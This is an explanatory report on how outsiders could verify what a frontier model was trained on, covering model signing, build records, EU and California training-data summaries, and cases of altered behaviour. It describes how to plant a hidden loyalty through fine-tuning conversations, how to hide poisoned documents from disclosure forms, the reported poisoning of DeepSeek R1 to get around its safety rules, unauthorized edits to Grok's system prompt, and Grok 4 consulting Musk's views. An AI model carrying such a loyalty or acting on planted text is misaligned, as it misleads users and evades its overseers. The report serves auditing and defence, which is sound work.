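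That is enough to check, for example, whether every batch matches its hash. It works poorly for finding hidden values, because an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to explore, follow up on oddities and ask new questions. Even a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm or some training data. Baker and colleagues suggest widening access step by step when results are ambiguous. First the tests would return more information, then the developer's own employees would inspect the declarations, and the verifier would read the code only as a last step.

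Protecting sensitive data also limits how long the evidence lasts. Baker and colleagues consider storing the data for only a few days, or storing only a small random sample. Either measure is sensible for an immediate check but would destroy the material that later tools need. They propose these measures mainly for users' prompts, which are more sensitive and less useful to keep than training data. But companies also train on users' conversations, so privacy rules may require a developer to delete some of the material that shaped its model's conduct.

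The filters create a similar conflict. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filtering methods secret and to divide the work among teams so that few insiders understand the whole system. They acknowledge that this concentrates power in those few. It also leaves fewer employees who could notice that a filter was letting the wrong documents through. An outside auditor who needs to see the whole system becomes one more person who could leak it.

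## What developers record and disclose today, and cases of altered behaviour

No frontier developer is publicly known to let outsiders replay its training or to give them chip-signed records of it. The fullest records come from open projects with smaller models, such as Open-1B and Apertus. Frontier companies publish system cards, which are safety reports that accompany a new model. These typically describe the training data in general terms and report tests of the finished model. Outsiders may also find signatures on model files and the summaries of training data that some governments now require.

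### Signed model files

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. The developer signs the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. Google (2023) argued that model developers should adopt Sigstore, a signing system, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of rules for building software securely and recording how it was built. Both already protect ordinary software.

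In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a program for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. If somebody changes a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they also change the list, the signature check fails.

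NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). This protects customers against download sites that alter models.

The coalition, another industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim:

- integrity claims, which give the model's hash
- provenance claims, which state the process and inputs that produced the model
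- property claims, which state, for example, the model's score on a test

Each claim comes with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim and that nobody has altered it, but A may have lied. The Coalition for Secure AI expects customers to stop trusting anyone they catch making a false claim. That is a real penalty for a false test score, which other people can check, but a weak one for a secret loyalty, which customers would first have to discover.

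Signatures in the OpenSSF format began as integrity claims, and Maruseac and colleagues listed training-data sources among the things they hoped to add later. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 60,000 conversations that favour its founder and then signs the weights, the signature is valid and accurate, since the file comes from the developer and hasn't changed. It would also be valid if an engineer had swapped the weights an hour before the signing. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. If the signed hashes differ, someone changed the weights in between. Early signing can expose a swap after training, but not undeclared steps or planted data before the first signature.

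### Records of how software was built

SLSA adds a signed record of the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. The record identifies the sources, so a customer can tell if a program was built from different ones. At higher levels, the build system must meet stricter security requirements, which makes the record harder to forge. The specification also covers how an organization looks after its source code. One of its examples is the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the code added a change that redirected funds. Requiring a second person to review every change could have caught it.

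For a model, the training run would be the build, and the datasets and training code would be the sources. But a frontier company owns the system that signs the record. The SLSA specification explicitly excludes organizations that produce malicious software on purpose. It cites SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious, and states that SLSA has no solution for such producers if their source code is closed. The same limit would apply to AI. Build records could help a company catch an insider who tampers with a model, which would also help its customers, but they can't help a customer who suspects the company's leadership.

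A SLSA level also applies only to the finished product, not to its components. A developer could have an excellent record of its own fine-tuning and no record of the base model it started from.

Tan and colleagues observe that developers rarely use cryptography to bind claims about data and code to the model. They propose a checkpoint for companies that use models from elsewhere. A program would examine each model's signatures and records, then admit, quarantine or block the model. It would quarantine models with insufficient evidence. A company that demanded signed training records at this checkpoint could admit very few current models.

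Hatta notes that publishing the weights, the code or the data alone doesn't let anyone verify that the published training produced the published weights. The top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs. This still doesn't guarantee that a rebuild gives identical weights, but the checkpoints would let a verifier run the memorization tests that Choi and colleagues developed.

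### What the law makes developers disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content when they put a new general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and explains how to fill it in. California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" with twelve items, listed in Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*.

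| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | New models from August 2025, older ones by August 2027 | Generative AI available to the public since January 2022 |
| Amount of data | One of three very broad ranges for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by size | Sources or owners of the datasets |
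| Text written by AI models | Names of the models, or a description if they aren't on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Filtering | Removal of illegal content and respect for copyright holders' objections | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |

The EU form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. Its question about text written by other models would help an auditor worried about subliminal learning. But developers don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and can describe most private datasets in general terms. A company that had its staff write 60,000 conversations to plant a loyalty in a model could truthfully describe them as example conversations for fine-tuning.

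An outsider's planted text would be just as hard to find. A developer that scraped a million domains would list only the largest 100,000. Someone planting 250 documents could put them on one of the 900,000 unlisted sites, or on a large site where they would be a negligible part of the content. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

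The mandatory sections do not cover system prompts or documents that a model retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. California's law exempts systems developed for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use, which are among the systems where a hidden loyalty would matter most. According to Mondaq, neither the statute nor any official guidance specifies how much detail a high-level summary needs.

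### Whether anyone checks the summaries

The EU's AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly and can order corrections. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the European Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used particular content. California's statute has no procedure for comparing a summary with the data.

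The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm received additional questions. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that the office asked leading AI companies about their security practices. Good answers could show how a company protects its weights from intruders, which bears on tampering by outsiders and insiders, but they wouldn't establish what a model was trained on. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of evidence that a summary is false.

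Independent researchers have graded the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 measures of how clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and understandable a summary is. After an exhaustive search, the researchers had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which Blankvoort and colleagues wrote that March, reports that Apertus received top grades and Microsoft's Phi failed.

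Large developers began to comply around the start of enforcement. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and a summary for GPT-5.2 followed a day later. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also published summaries. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, gives Anthropic's summary overall scores of 100 per cent for completeness and 60 per cent for correctness. The lab's online table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also grades summaries from DeepSeek (D+ on both scales) and for Microsoft's Phi-4 (D and F).

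These grades encourage developers to write good documents, but the graders don't have the training data and can compare a summary only with other public information. A false summary could therefore score well if it agreed with the developer's other statements. If the Apertus team had released the model from its discarded run with a summary based on the plan, that summary might have earned the same top grades.

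OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Zhu and colleagues' test for a common origin could check this claim, but only for someone who had the weights of both models. The summary also applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls for updates every six months after further training, or sooner if the new data make a significant difference. A few thousand added conversations would hardly do that, so two releases that behave differently could share one summary.

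### The commitments of September 2026

Three announcements could bring outsiders closer to the records. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Six companies, including these two, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an external auditor but is not legally enforceable. OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

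As announced, none of these commits a developer to keeping a sealed training record or letting anyone replay it. An evaluator inside a company might see data and logs that no outsider sees now, but would depend on the company for access and would still need a way to check that the logs were authentic. An external auditor of internal controls would normally check whether a company follows its own procedures, so if those procedures required two people to approve every change to a grading rubric, the auditor could look at the approvals. A safety case could cite a training record as evidence, and its reviewers could insist that it do so.

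### The changes to Grok's system prompt

The publicly known cases of altered behaviour are a biased sample, because the public learns of a change only if its effects are noticeable or someone discloses it. The cases still indicate which evidence would have helped.

In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said twice that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had got around its review process and changed the prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political subject.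 It then started publishing Grok's prompts and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

Both changes were made outside the weights, the last of the five places where tampering can occur. They were discovered because users saw the instruction in one case and the odd replies in the other. Training provenance would not have revealed either change, because the prompt plays no part in training.

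The simplest protection is a second reviewer whom nobody can bypass, as in the SushiSwap example. Publishing the prompts also helps, since outsiders can read them, but proving that the servers use the published text would require signed reports from an enclave. The public has only xAI's word that its leadership didn't know about the edits. A log of changes and approvals, with a copy kept outside the company, could have supported or contradicted that account.

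A subtler edit might have lasted longer. The May change was so clumsy that Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction to rely on certain newspapers when discussing one politician would have affected fewer answers, and each might have looked reasonable.

### Grok consulting its owner's views

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts first. Users noticed because the chat window displayed its searches. The parts of the system prompt that users could extract contained no instruction to do this.

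xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but knew that xAI had built it, and so looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the system prompt to discourage this. If the explanation is right, nobody tampered with anything, and the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, because nobody intended it.

The same behaviour could also come from fine-tuning conversations that treat Musk as an authority (harmful content in declared data, the third place) or from a rubric that rewards agreement with the company (a slanted recipe, the fourth place). Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart by watching the model search.

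This is the one Grok case in which a training record would have been valuable. An auditor could look for deference to Musk in the fine-tuning data and the graders, remove any they found, then repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the searches stopped. Finding none would make xAI's account more credible. Proof that xAI had trained the model as declared would not help on its own, because it is consistent with both explanations.

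### The poisoning of DeepSeek R1

The reported attack on DeepSeek R1 also belongs to the third place, harmful content inside the training data. Banerjee and Aarne present the text that Pliny the Liberator put into public code repositories as proof that attacks on AI integrity already happen outside the laboratory. Their source is an account that Pliny published with Figueroa. The case therefore became known because Pliny announced it, as a hostile government would not have done, and not because a filter or an audit caught it.

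The evidence that the planted files caused the behaviour is also incomplete. Outsiders can observe that certain prompts got around the model's safety rules, but they can't see whether the files were in its training data. The prompts might have worked on an unpoisoned model, or a chatbot with web search might have read the files while answering. R1's weights are public, so a researcher can rule out web search by running the model offline. They could also measure whether it predicts the planted text better than similar text that was never online.

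With a searchable training record like the one in Liu and Sharma's system, DeepSeek could more quickly find out whether R1 trained on the planted text and at which steps. Engineers could then retrain without the files and see whether the prompts still worked. But the record alone would not have alerted anyone to the planted text. The EU's form would have revealed even less, since a developer that scraped those repositories would at most have listed the code-hosting site among its domains.
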